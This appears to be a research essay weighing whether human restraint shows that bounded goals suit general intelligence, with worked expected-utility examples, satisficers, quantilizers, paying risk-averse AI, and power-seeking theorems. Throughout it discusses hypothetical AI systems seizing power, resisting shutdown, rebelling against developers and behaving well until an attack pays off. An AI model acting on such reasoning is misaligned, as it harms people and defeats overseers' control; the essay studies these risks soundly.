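# Does Human General Intelligence Show That Bounded Goals Are Compatible with General Intelligence?

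## The argument from the human case

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to reach goals across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and humans are its best-known example. Most humans want fairly limited things, such as a home, tolerable work and the company of people they like, and hardly any try to take control of everything around them. Some people in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) find this hopeful, arguing that if humans can be both intelligent and restrained, a capable artificial agent could be too. Others reply that humans hold back because they share values, or because no human has ever had enough power to do otherwise, and that neither need be true of a machine.

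Written out, the argument is short:

1. Humans are general intelligences.
2. Most humans pursue bounded goals and make no catastrophic bid for power.
3. So general intelligence is compatible with bounded goals.

"Power" here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes through resources, position or control over others. An attempt to gain power is catastrophic if it would ruin or kill a great many people.

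Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, though writers on AI risk define intelligence differently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes it to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The philosophers Müller and Cannon, whose critique Häggström (2021) discusses, object that the usual case for AI risk relies on general intelligence in one premise and on merely instrumental intelligence in another. Humans have both kinds, so the difference matters little for premise 1.

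Premise 2 needs more care because it combines a claim about what people want with a claim about what they do, and we can observe only what they do. A woman who runs one shoe shop and never tries to corner the market may want only one shop, or she may want all of them but know that she would fail. Her behaviour is the same either way, and most of the disagreement over the human case comes from this difficulty in inferring what people want from what they do.

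### Four senses of "bounded"

A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully meet with limited resources, time or reach. In practice people use the word for four different limits:

- **Quantity.** A host wants six chairs for dinner. A seventh adds nothing.
- **Time.** Only a certain stretch of time matters. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, mentions a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them, and who therefore has no reason to go off and gather resources for better chess-playing.
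- **Reach.** A gardener cares about her own garden and not about the rest of the street.
- **Effort.** A man gives himself one lunch hour to find a birthday present and buys the first decent thing he sees. This limit belongs to the way he pursues the goal, not to the goal itself. An agent that accepts any option that is good enough, instead of looking for the best, is a satisficer.

A goal can be bounded in one sense and unbounded in another. The goal of keeping one small house standing forever is limited in quantity and reach but not in time, and the lack of a time limit could justify a great deal of fortification. So the claim that humans have bounded goals is indefinite until someone says which kind of limit they mean.

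### The worry that the argument answers

The argument from human restraint responds to earlier arguments that intelligent machines would lack such restraint. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that giving an AI system harmless goals is not enough to make it harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) is a robot that plays chess. It needs computing resources to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has a reason to seek both even if it cares only about chess.

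Bostrom's version combines two theses. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means: survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even without malice or a desire for power for its own sake, an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself, and humans could be both a threat and a resource.

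The worry is about what follows from having a goal and being good at pursuing it. Humans have goals and are fairly good at pursuing them, so the worry should apparently apply to them too, but mostly it does not seem to.

### Who has drawn on the human case

Grace writes that she wants some good romance, and that trying to take over the universe does not look like the best way to get it. She says the same of nearly all her goals. She treats whether a takeover would help with a given goal as a quantitative, empirical question, and her answer is "not remotely" for almost all human goals.

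However, she rejects the plan mostly because taking over the universe would be extremely hard and take enormous resources. She grants that if she could have the universe without any effort, it would help a little even with romance. She then asks how much easier a takeover would be for an AI system, and whether the difference is large enough to turn a laughable plan into the obviously best one. Her example therefore shows that a takeover isn't worth the effort for someone in her position. That could be true even of an agent with quite unbounded goals, so the example does not really show that her goals are bounded.

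Bostrom had already allowed for human restraint. He noted that people seek far more than their basic needs require, and that much of the surplus goes on status, mates, friends and influence. He thought it entirely unwarranted to infer that a superintelligence without social rivals would stop at some modest level, because advanced technology would both widen the uses of raw matter and energy and make them easier to get. He added that agents without such technology, or in competition with others of similar powers, may often find further acquisition not worth the effort. Every human who has ever lived fits that description, so ordinary human restraint is roughly what we should expect if his thesis is true, and it can hardly count as strong evidence against it.

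In Scientific American's 2019 *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. They said humans associate intelligence with dominance because they descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence was key to social rank and so to reproduction. They cited other intelligent animals to show that the two need not go together. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, and female orangutans do not seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, don't need a survival instinct. LeCun later put more weight on social structure.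 Futurism quotes him as tying drives for dominance or submission to humans being "a social species with hierarchical structure".

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that intelligence itself creates a desire for power. Omohundro and Bostrom did not think that. The machine they describe seeks resources because they are useful for achieving its goals. Another problem is that if evolution gave humans their desire for dominance, it presumably also gave them sympathy and shame, so a machine that was not shaped by natural selection would lack those too.

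LeCun and Zador answered the first of these objections almost at once, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that in a simple enough model, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will disable a person who might switch it off. LeCun answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself. He also pointed out that societies have long corrected bad human objectives through education, laws and the desire for acceptance. Zador added that killing humans is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because humans will retaliate. These are three separate explanations of restraint (the goal is completed, society shapes the agent, the agent is too weak), and a change in circumstances could invalidate some of them but not others.

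Steven Byrnes's 2026 dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) gives the same argument to a fictional optimist. The optimist observes that humans and large language models are the only minds anyone has seen outside fiction, and that roughly 100% of them are not ruthless sociopaths, then asks why the next kind should be different. Byrnes, who does expect it to be different, questions how one could "pick some random mind", since minds come from particular processes. He thinks humans are not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts specifically. AI builders might do something similar, but in his view they do not yet know how.

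Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, uses the human case to make a more modest argument that imperfect values and resistance to correction do not by themselves lead to catastrophe. He notes that humans do not perfectly share one another's values and generally resist death and brainwashing, yet they are not currently aiming to kill everyone.

### Three conclusions of different strength

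People who cite the human case may be defending any of three claims:

- **Possible:** a general intelligence with bounded goals can exist.
- **Likely:** most general intelligences that could arise would have bounded goals.
- **What training will produce:** the methods that companies actually use to build AI will yield such a mind.

The human case is enough to show that bounded goals and general intelligence can coexist, because possibility requires only one example. This assumes that at least some people really do have bounded wants and don't merely lack opportunities, but it would be odd if nobody did. The example adds little to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which already implies that a bounded goal could be combined with high intelligence. Bostrom doubts that such an agent's conduct would be as modest as its goal.

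Estimating how likely general intelligences are to have bounded goals requires a representative sample of them, and humanity is a poor one. Although there are billions of humans, they share a brain design, an evolutionary history and a need to be raised by other humans. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Studying more humans would not make the sample more representative.

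A claim about what kind of mind training will produce requires evidence about training. Even if most possible minds were restrained, a particular training method could consistently produce unrestrained ones, and the reverse is also possible. Human behaviour is relevant only if we can explain why humans are restrained and have reason to think the same cause would operate in the machine.

Stuart Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh made a similar division early on in *AI prediction case study 5*, splitting Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI system could end up with his drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. They found good support for the weak claim but offered humans as potential counterexamples to the strong one, since many people make no effort to become more rational, some avoid it on principle, and many reject high-powered careers. A reader objected below the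 post that someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure is only trading a means for an end, as any sensible agent would. That seems right about that example, but it does not explain why some people avoid learning on principle, which the same reader attributed to the peculiarities of evolved human minds.

Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the strong claim requires assuming either that typical superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a significant part of the human race, or that typical humans would also develop the drives if they were made superintelligent. Researchers could test the first assumption by studying what motivates people, and the second by looking at what happens when people gain abilities or power they used to lack.

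### Four candidate causes

There are at least four explanations of why most people make no bid for control. Their wants may be satiable, so that beyond some level more resources add little or nothing. Their coherence may be limited, meaning that their choices only partly fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Someone who wants different things on different days will not push any single aim to its extreme. They may have social motives, which are drives to sympathise, win approval and follow norms. Byrnes favours a version of this explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, and finds unsatisfying the usual alternatives, such as that humans are not smart or reflective enough. Or they may lack the power, so that a bid would fail or lose them more than it gained.

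The four come apart when a person's power grows.

| Cause of restraint | Prediction when the person's power grows |
|---|---|
| Satiable wants | The person stops at about the same point as before and leaves the extra power unused. |
| Limited coherence | The new power goes to scattered and partly conflicting uses. Restraint lasts unless something, such as advisers or time to reflect, makes the person more consistent. |
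| Social motives | The person holds back even where nobody can punish them, but less so towards people whose feelings and opinions they do not care about. |
| Limited power | The person takes more as taking becomes cheaper. |

At ordinary levels of power, though, all four causes predict the same behavior, so we can learn little from ordinary restraint about which one mainly holds people back. We can treat the causes as rival hypotheses and give each a prior probability of 25%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is its prior times the likelihood (the chance of that observation if the hypothesis is true), divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses. Suppose we observe an ordinary person who makes no bid for control. Each hypothesis makes this very likely, say around 0.9, so the probabilities remain almost exactly 25%, as the second column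 of the table below shows.

The other columns concern a person with nearly unchecked power. All the likelihoods are invented for illustration.

| Main cause | Ordinary person holds back: likelihood | Probability afterwards | Unchecked person holds back: likelihood | Probability if they hold back | Probability if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable wants | 0.92 | 25.5% | 0.9 | 38% | 6% |
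| Limited coherence | 0.88 | 24.4% | 0.7 | 29% | 19% |
| Social motives | 0.90 | 24.9% | 0.7 | 29% | 19% |
| Limited power | 0.91 | 25.2% | 0.1 | 4% | 56% |

Adding more cases of ordinary restraint does not reliably strengthen the evidence, because the result depends on small differences between likelihoods that nobody knows to the second decimal. Taken at face value, the differences in the first column imply that a hundred independent cases would favour satiable wants over limited coherence by about 85 to 1. If all four likelihoods are exactly 0.9, a million cases change nothing. A single person with unchecked power provides much stronger evidence. The probability of limited power falls from 25% to 4% if that person holds back, and rises to 56% if they do not.

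The calculation is too simple in one respect, because the causes can operate together. The owner of the shoe shop may have modest wants, care what her neighbours think and lack the capital to expand, in which case removing any one of these might not change her behaviour.

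## When a bounded goal still gives a reason to seek power

Satiable wants are the most obvious of the four explanations, but a person who wants very little can still have a reason to gather power, because power protects what they have. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only with death. He argued that even a man who would be content with moderate power may still seek more, because otherwise he "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he already has. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

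Two chapters later, Hobbes added that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they have to expand too, because they cannot survive for long by defence alone.

The argument holds only if the person wants to keep the good and not just get it once, if their present means leave it at some risk, and if more power would lower that risk. Getting the power must also be no more dangerous than doing without it, and for most people it would be more dangerous. Hobbes himself thought humans so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with allies, so anyone who tries to master everyone else is taking a large gamble. His remedy was a state strong enough to frighten everybody, which makes a quiet life safer and a grab for power more dangerous.

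The modern argument about bounded goals has the same structure. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI system whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the system still has a use for more resources, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has counted correctly. It can count again and build better instruments to count with. The goal limits the number of paperclips but not the effort that can go into reducing the remaining doubt. Like Hobbes's man, who worries about his neighbours, the system can use extra power to make the same good more probable, but not to get more of it.

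### A worked example

How strong is this incentive? Suppose an agent has a very simple utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). It gets 1 if it ends the year with at least 100 units of some resource, and 0 otherwise. The agent is a maximiser, meaning that it picks whatever has the highest expected utility, and it has two options:

- **The ordinary route** (working, trading, asking) succeeds with probability 0.99.
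- **A seizure of power** succeeds with probability q. If it succeeds, the agent meets its goal with probability 0.999. If it fails, the agent gets 0.

The ordinary route is worth 0.99 and the seizure is worth 0.999 × q, so the agent seizes power only if q is greater than 0.99 / 0.999, which is about 0.991.

Below that figure, the agent does not seek power, even though it has no scruples and no fondness for anyone. If its abilities improve until q reaches 0.995, it attacks, with its goal unchanged. An observer who had watched it behave well at q = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 would have had no warning, because a genuinely peaceful agent would have behaved the same way.

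However, the agent gains very little by attacking. At q = 0.995 the seizure is worth 0.994, only 0.004 more than the ordinary route. If the agent had a mild aversion to harming others that lowered the value of any attempt by 0.01, an attempt would never be worth making, because even a seizure that is certain to succeed gains only 0.009 without the aversion.

An aversion of 0.01 makes no practical difference to an agent whose utility is linear in resources. To keep the scales comparable, let 100 units still be worth 1, so that 200 units are worth 2 and so on. The ordinary route brings 100 units with probability 0.99, as before. A successful seizure followed by a successful year brings a million units, worth 10,000. At q = 0.995, the seizure is worth about 9,940, and the aversion would have to be about a million times stronger to stop the agent. Without any aversion, the agent attacks once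 its chance of success exceeds roughly 1 in 10,090, and the aversion of 0.01 only raises that threshold to 1 in 9,990.

An agent whose goal is limited in quantity still has a reason to seek power, but the limit can weaken that reason enough for a small scruple to outweigh it, which helps only if the agent has such a scruple.

It also depends on the ordinary route being good. If that route succeeded only half the time, the bounded agent would attack at any q above about 0.5. At q = 0.995 it would gain 0.49 by attacking, and an aversion of 0.01 would not stop it, just as it does not stop the linear agent. If the ordinary route succeeded with probability 0.9995, the agent would never attack. The same agent can thus be harmless in a well-run society and dangerous in a lawless one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, describes an AI system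 whose ordinary route is close to worthless. The system wants paperclips, but its developers will modify it or shut it down if it openly starts making them, so it has little to lose by rebelling.

### What weakens the incentive

**Short horizons.** Grace argues that maximising utility gives an agent a reason to alter the universe drastically only if it cares enough about the distant future compared with the near future, which her timed chess player doesn't. She adds that humans set goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have limited economic reason to train very long-term goals into AI systems, though such goals could also arise unintentionally.

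The worked example shows how much the time horizon matters. Suppose the agent scores 1 only if it keeps its 100 units for a number of years in a row. Its chance of keeping them through each year is 0.99 by ordinary means and 0.999 once it holds power.

| Years | Ordinary route succeeds | Goal is met after a successful seizure | Agent attacks if q exceeds | The same, with an aversion of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
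| 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.991 | never attacks |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.924 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.405 | 0.416 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.0001 | 0.027 |

The quantity is 100 units in every row. Over a century, an agent that wants only to keep those units will attack even when its chance of success is below 50%, and the scruple that completely stopped it in the one-year case barely affects its decision. People who call a goal bounded usually mean that the quantity is limited, but here the time limit mostly determines whether the agent attacks.

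A short horizon discourages an agent from seeking power only if gaining that power would take too long to help. The chess player ignores the outside world because nothing they could do there would help before the clock runs out. If they could seize something useful in two seconds, the deadline would give them no reason not to. More capable agents might also act faster, so the same deadline might restrain them less.

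**Discounting.** An agent that values later success slightly less than earlier success has a reason to avoid slow plans. Suppose the one-year agent discounts by 1% a year, and a seizure would delay its success by one year. Even a seizure that was certain to work would be worth 0.989, less than the 0.99 the agent can get without one. The linear agent, with the same discount rate and q at 0.995, would accept a delay of a little over nine centuries.

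**Effort.** Seizing power is hard work, and in the calculation a penalty for effort has the same effect as the aversion to harm. A penalty above 0.004 is enough to stop the one-year agent at q = 0.995. As an agent becomes more capable, seizing power usually takes it less effort, but its dislike of hurting people need not weaken. Grace's lack of interest in taking over the universe for the sake of romance rests on effort, so it is the less durable restraint.

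**Risk aversion.** An agent is risk-averse in resources if each further unit is worth less to it than the one before, so that it would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an agent dislikes most attempts to seize power because they are gambles. But seizing power is sometimes the safer option, as it is in the worked example when q is 0.995. Hobbes's man, similarly, acquires more because he is cautious.

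### Satisficers

Several writers have tried to build restraint into how the agent chooses. The simplest proposal is a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility is at or above a set level. People often confuse satisficers with agents like the one-year agent above, which has a bounded utility function but still tries to gain the last fraction of a per cent of expected utility.

If the agent is instead a satisficer with its threshold set at 0.98, the ordinary route passes at 0.99, and so does seizing power when q is 0.995. The rule favours neither, so the agent's choice depends on details such as the order in which it considers its options. If its designers carelessly set the threshold at 0.993, the ordinary route fails and the agent has to seize power.

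Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises a further problem. A satisficer that can modify itself can turn itself into a maximiser. That option has high expected utility, so it is good enough, and nothing in the satisficer's design counts against choosing it. The argument seems better at showing that a satisficer may become a maximiser than that it wants to. Still, if none of the options it has found is good enough, becoming a better optimiser is a natural way to look for one that is.

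A designer could add a rule for choosing among the acceptable options, such as taking the one that disturbs the world least. That would help, but the safety would then come from the measure of disturbance, which someone would have to define.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* replaces the fixed level with a random choice. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, with their usual frequencies. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top fraction f of the distribution, and draws one action at random from what remains. When f = 1, it copies the base distribution. As f shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

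Keeping the top fraction f can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/f. Expected harm of any one kind, even a kind the designers never thought of, is therefore at most 1/f times what the base distribution would have caused.

Suppose one in a million actions in the base distribution is an attempt to seize power, and these attempts have the highest expected utility. A maximiser would choose one every time. A quantilizer that samples at random from the top 1% would choose one with probability 1 in 10,000, which is far less often than the maximiser but a hundred times more often than sampling from the whole base distribution.

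The guarantee covers a single choice. If the agent makes 10,000 independent choices like this, it has about a 63% chance of attempting at least one seizure, compared with about 1% for the base distribution. One could quantilize over whole plans instead of single steps, but then the base distribution has to assign sensible probabilities to very long plans. The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If that distribution consists of human actions, its safety comes from whatever restrained the humans, including their weakness, and an action that is harmless when a person takes it may not be harmless when a much more capable system does. The agent also needs a small f to be useful, so its owners will be tempted to keep lowering it.

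### Limits on training, and goals with several parts

Satisficers and quantilizers restrict how hard an agent searches for good actions. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit at an earlier point, on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI systems during training. They divide the gap between a trained system and the best possible one for its objective into three errors:

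- **Approximation error:** the model cannot represent the ideal solution.
- **Estimation error:** the training data differ from the world.
- **Optimisation error:** the training process stops short of the best solution available.

The system satisfies its stated objective only if all three are zero, and in practice none is. The objective itself is also an imperfect statement of what the developers want. With such gaps, strong enough optimisation can lead to Goodhart's law, in which pushing up a proxy eventually makes the real aim worse. Since nobody can tell in advance at what point this will happen, Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a limit set on principle. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to know where to set the limit. A developer who doesn't know where that point is has to stop well short of it, while competing with others who guess that it is further away.

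A developer who aims for "100 units and no more" may get a system with a slightly different goal. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) grant that an agent could want to solve one problem and then want nothing else. But they expect a trained system's goals to have many components, some ambitious and some not, and they doubt that every component would stop motivating the system once it had reached a bounded outcome. They also think that projects on the scale of curing cancer require somewhat ambitious goals, so the developer has to hit a narrow range where the goals are ambitious enough to be useful but modest enough to be safe.

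The worked example supports their worry about components. The one-year agent with an aversion of 0.01 never attacks. Suppose it also slightly values resources in general, at 0.001 for each 100 units. Nobody would notice this preference at ordinary resource levels. But a seizure that brings in a million units now yields an extra 10, and the agent attacks once q exceeds about 0.09. When the stakes are high, an agent that combines a bounded goal with a small unbounded one behaves much like the unbounded agent.

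It is less clear whether a large project needs an ambitious goal. A system could carry out a long project by completing many limited tasks, each assigned by someone else. Barnett and Gillen would answer that new science involves obstacles nobody can specify in advance, so the system itself has to aim at the final outcome. Even then, that outcome could be limited in time and reach. How precisely training can shape goals is a separate, empirical question.

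### Paying a risk-averse machine

Forethought proposes that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and then pay them for their work. Even if a system turns out to have bad goals, it should then prefer a likely wage to a small chance of seizing power.

The recommended form is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility rises with wealth but always stays below 1. The agent is also equally willing to take a given gamble at every level of wealth.

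Take α = 0.01 per dollar. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would bring vast wealth, worth practically 1, while failure leaves the agent with nothing. Suppose also that the agent sees only a 51% chance that humans will honour their promise to pay x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

that is, if x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought gives the figure as $394, to be understood as the present value of all future payments. If the agent discounts the future at 10% a year, that comes to about ten cents a day. An agent that valued resources linearly would want more than half the universe to turn down the same rebellion.

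We can put the ordinary route and the seizure from the worked example into the same formula. Suppose the ordinary route pays x dollars with probability 0.99, and a successful seizure leads to vast wealth with probability 0.999.

| Chance that a seizure succeeds (q) | Payment needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $70 |
| 0.9 | $239 |
| 0.99 | $691 |
| 0.995 | no sum is enough |

Payment stops working at q = 0.991, the same point at which the agent that wanted only 100 units changed its behaviour. The points match because both agents have an upper limit on their utility, so when the payment offered is large enough, both compare only the two probabilities.

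Forethought accepts that a system nearly certain of success will rebel. But it argues that weaker systems will probably come first, including earlier versions of the same system during training, and that these will have reason to suspect they are being tested or secretly monitored. Developers could pay them to reveal their bad goals and to help with research on making later systems safe. That seems a reasonable use of the time before stronger systems arrive, but it depends on having enough time and on the research succeeding.

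Setting α much higher is also dangerous, because the agent might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394. But developers have a wide range of α to choose from. With α ten thousand times smaller than in the example, the price of cooperation rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the labour of a very capable system.

Forethought also suggests that this reluctance to gamble with resources may largely explain why so few people try to seize control of everything. If so, human restraint depends on two of the four causes together. People value additional resources less as they gain more, which makes them unwilling to gamble, and their power is limited, which makes any takeover a gamble. Without limits on their power, their unwillingness to gamble would restrain them much less.

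It is unclear whether developers can produce this attitude, because they can only afford to train on small sums, and the protection has to hold when the prize is enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* investigates this gap with the small model Qwen3-8B. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report that in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, the effect of fine-tuning a model on risk-averse answers partly carried over to much larger payoffs.

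Dhoot and colleagues wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to answer as if the description were always in their prompt. In one test question, a model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles. The first is an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second is a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the training target, takes the first and gives up about $665,000 in expected money, which is strange by human standards.

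The training worked better on some models than on others. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, an unintended effect. The models were fairly small, their choices were hypothetical, and they had no real chance to seize power, so the results are weak evidence about how a system with such a chance would act.

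### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The worked example has made-up numbers and only two options. Alexander Turner and colleagues sought a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent's actions affect which state it enters next and each state carries a reward. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the best total reward an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A state therefore has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

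A small example shows how the proof works. An agent at a fork can go left, to a single final state in which it is switched off, or right, to a room with doors to three other final states. If the four final states have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them, and in 18 of these the best state is on the right. An agent that cares only about where it ends up therefore goes right in three quarters of the cases. The general theorem uses a symmetry condition instead of counting. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states make the larger side optimal as make the smaller side optimal.

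The result relies on the strong assumptions that the model has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and acts optimally, and that the environment has the required symmetry. Above all, "most reward functions" means most of the functions produced by shuffling rewards among states, not most of the reward functions a company would write or most of the goals a system would learn.

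The theorem also has limited implications for bounded goals. Suppose the state on the left satisfies an agent's goal as well as one of the states on the right does. Both directions are then optimal, and the case counts for both sides in the theorem. Bounded goals often produce this indifference in a world without uncertainty. Something like Hobbes's insecurity, the 1% chance that the ordinary route fails, is needed to turn indifference into a preference for power. And because the theorem depends only on which action is best, not on how much better it is, it cannot distinguish a gain of 0.004 from a gain of 9,939.

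David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raises five challenges to results of this kind. Much of his criticism concerns the gap between the formal conclusion and the fear that motivates it. An agent that avoids being switched off or keeps several options open is seeking power in Turner's sense, but showing that an agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity requires a separate argument.

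Other work addresses parts of this. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the result from optimal agents to a wide class of decision rules that can be redirected by changing the goal, including some satisficers. A satisficer that picks at random among good-enough outcomes tends to end up where most of those outcomes are. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumed that training leaves an agent with a goal drawn from the set of all goals consistent with the rewards it received, and showed that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result depends heavily on this assumption, and a training method might strongly favour some of those goals over others. Turner has since warned against reading his theorems about optimal agents as predictions about trained ones.

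In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires, and having more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that these results support Bostrom's fear weakly at best. The bias against chance discourages a risky takeover but encourages one that would remove the last uncertainties.

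In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune and a seat in parliament each let an agent do things that the other does not. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost anything has more power than its rivals on any reasonable measure. Such agents resemble the agent in the worked example once q has passed 0.991, and no human has been in that position with respect to the whole world.

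## Whether human wants are bounded

Many economics textbooks assume that people always want more than they have. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain quotes one by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that attributes scarcity to "unlimited wants in a world of limited resources". If everyone's wants were literally unlimited, satiable wants could not explain why most people don't try to gain power. But Bain, a social psychologist, found that the textbooks offer little evidence for the assumption beyond anecdotes, such as the person who buys a car and soon wants a better one.

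### How much money people say they want

Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked roughly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their absolutely ideal life and then choose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, as Bain describes in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022). The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold each time, up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. All eight lotteries had the same odds, and winning a fortune this way wouldn't require the long hours, risky investments or crime that might otherwise have put people off. The study therefore comes closer than most to separating what people want from what they think they could get.

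In every country, only a minority (8% to 39%) chose the top prize. In most countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. Younger people chose the top prize more often, but gender, education and socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference.

Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that many people chose a prize between $1 million and $10 million, few chose $1 billion, and a large group chose $100 billion. In the first sample, of around 2,000 people, 32% of the Americans and 8% of the Chinese chose $100 billion. In the second, of nearly 6,000, the share ranged from 11% of the Russians to 39% of the Indonesians. Apparently, some people had a specific amount in mind, while others saw no reason to limit how much they chose.

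It is a little odd that anyone turned down the larger prizes, since a winner of $100 billion could keep $10 million and give away the rest. Someone who is merely satisfied at $10 million therefore has no reason to prefer the smaller prize. Perhaps participants thought a huge fortune would be a burden, requiring bodyguards and attracting relatives who want money. Or perhaps they took the question literally and named the price of a pleasant private life, in which case the study doesn't show what they would do with more money. The choice was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by choosing a smaller prize.

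Even at face value, the result explains less about restraint than it seems to. Hardly any of the participants can have had $10 million. A bus driver who would be content with that sum is still millions short of it, yet he doesn't rob banks. Being satisfied could restrain him only once he had the money, so something else must be restraining him now. Wants of this size also wouldn't prevent conflict by themselves, because giving $10 million to each of 8 billion people would take $80 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. The minority with larger wants is also big. If only 8% of humanity wanted $100 billion each, that would be more than 600 million people, and something other than satiation must stop them from trying to take it.

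Some economists replied that Bain had overlooked contrary evidence. They cited Richard Easterlin, who used a US survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. The survey listed ten goods, including a second car, a vacation home and travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more goods than they had.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. But a list of ten goods can't show whether wants are bounded, because anyone who owns all ten has nothing left to report, whatever else they want. The survey's broader questions are more useful. Bain says that only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average,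 and that the share who wanted wealth grew between the 1970s and the 1990s.

Bain complains that journals have resisted this reanalysis because insatiable wants are a founding principle of economics. But one journal's chief editor, in rejecting it, told him that very few economists seriously believe wants are literally insatiable. If the editor is right, the disagreement is about how quickly wants weaken as people get richer.

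### Income and happiness

For years the best-known evidence on that question was Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 finding that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth then found that it keeps rising. To find out why the two findings differed, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed Killingsworth's data, in which 33,391 employed US adults had answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks.

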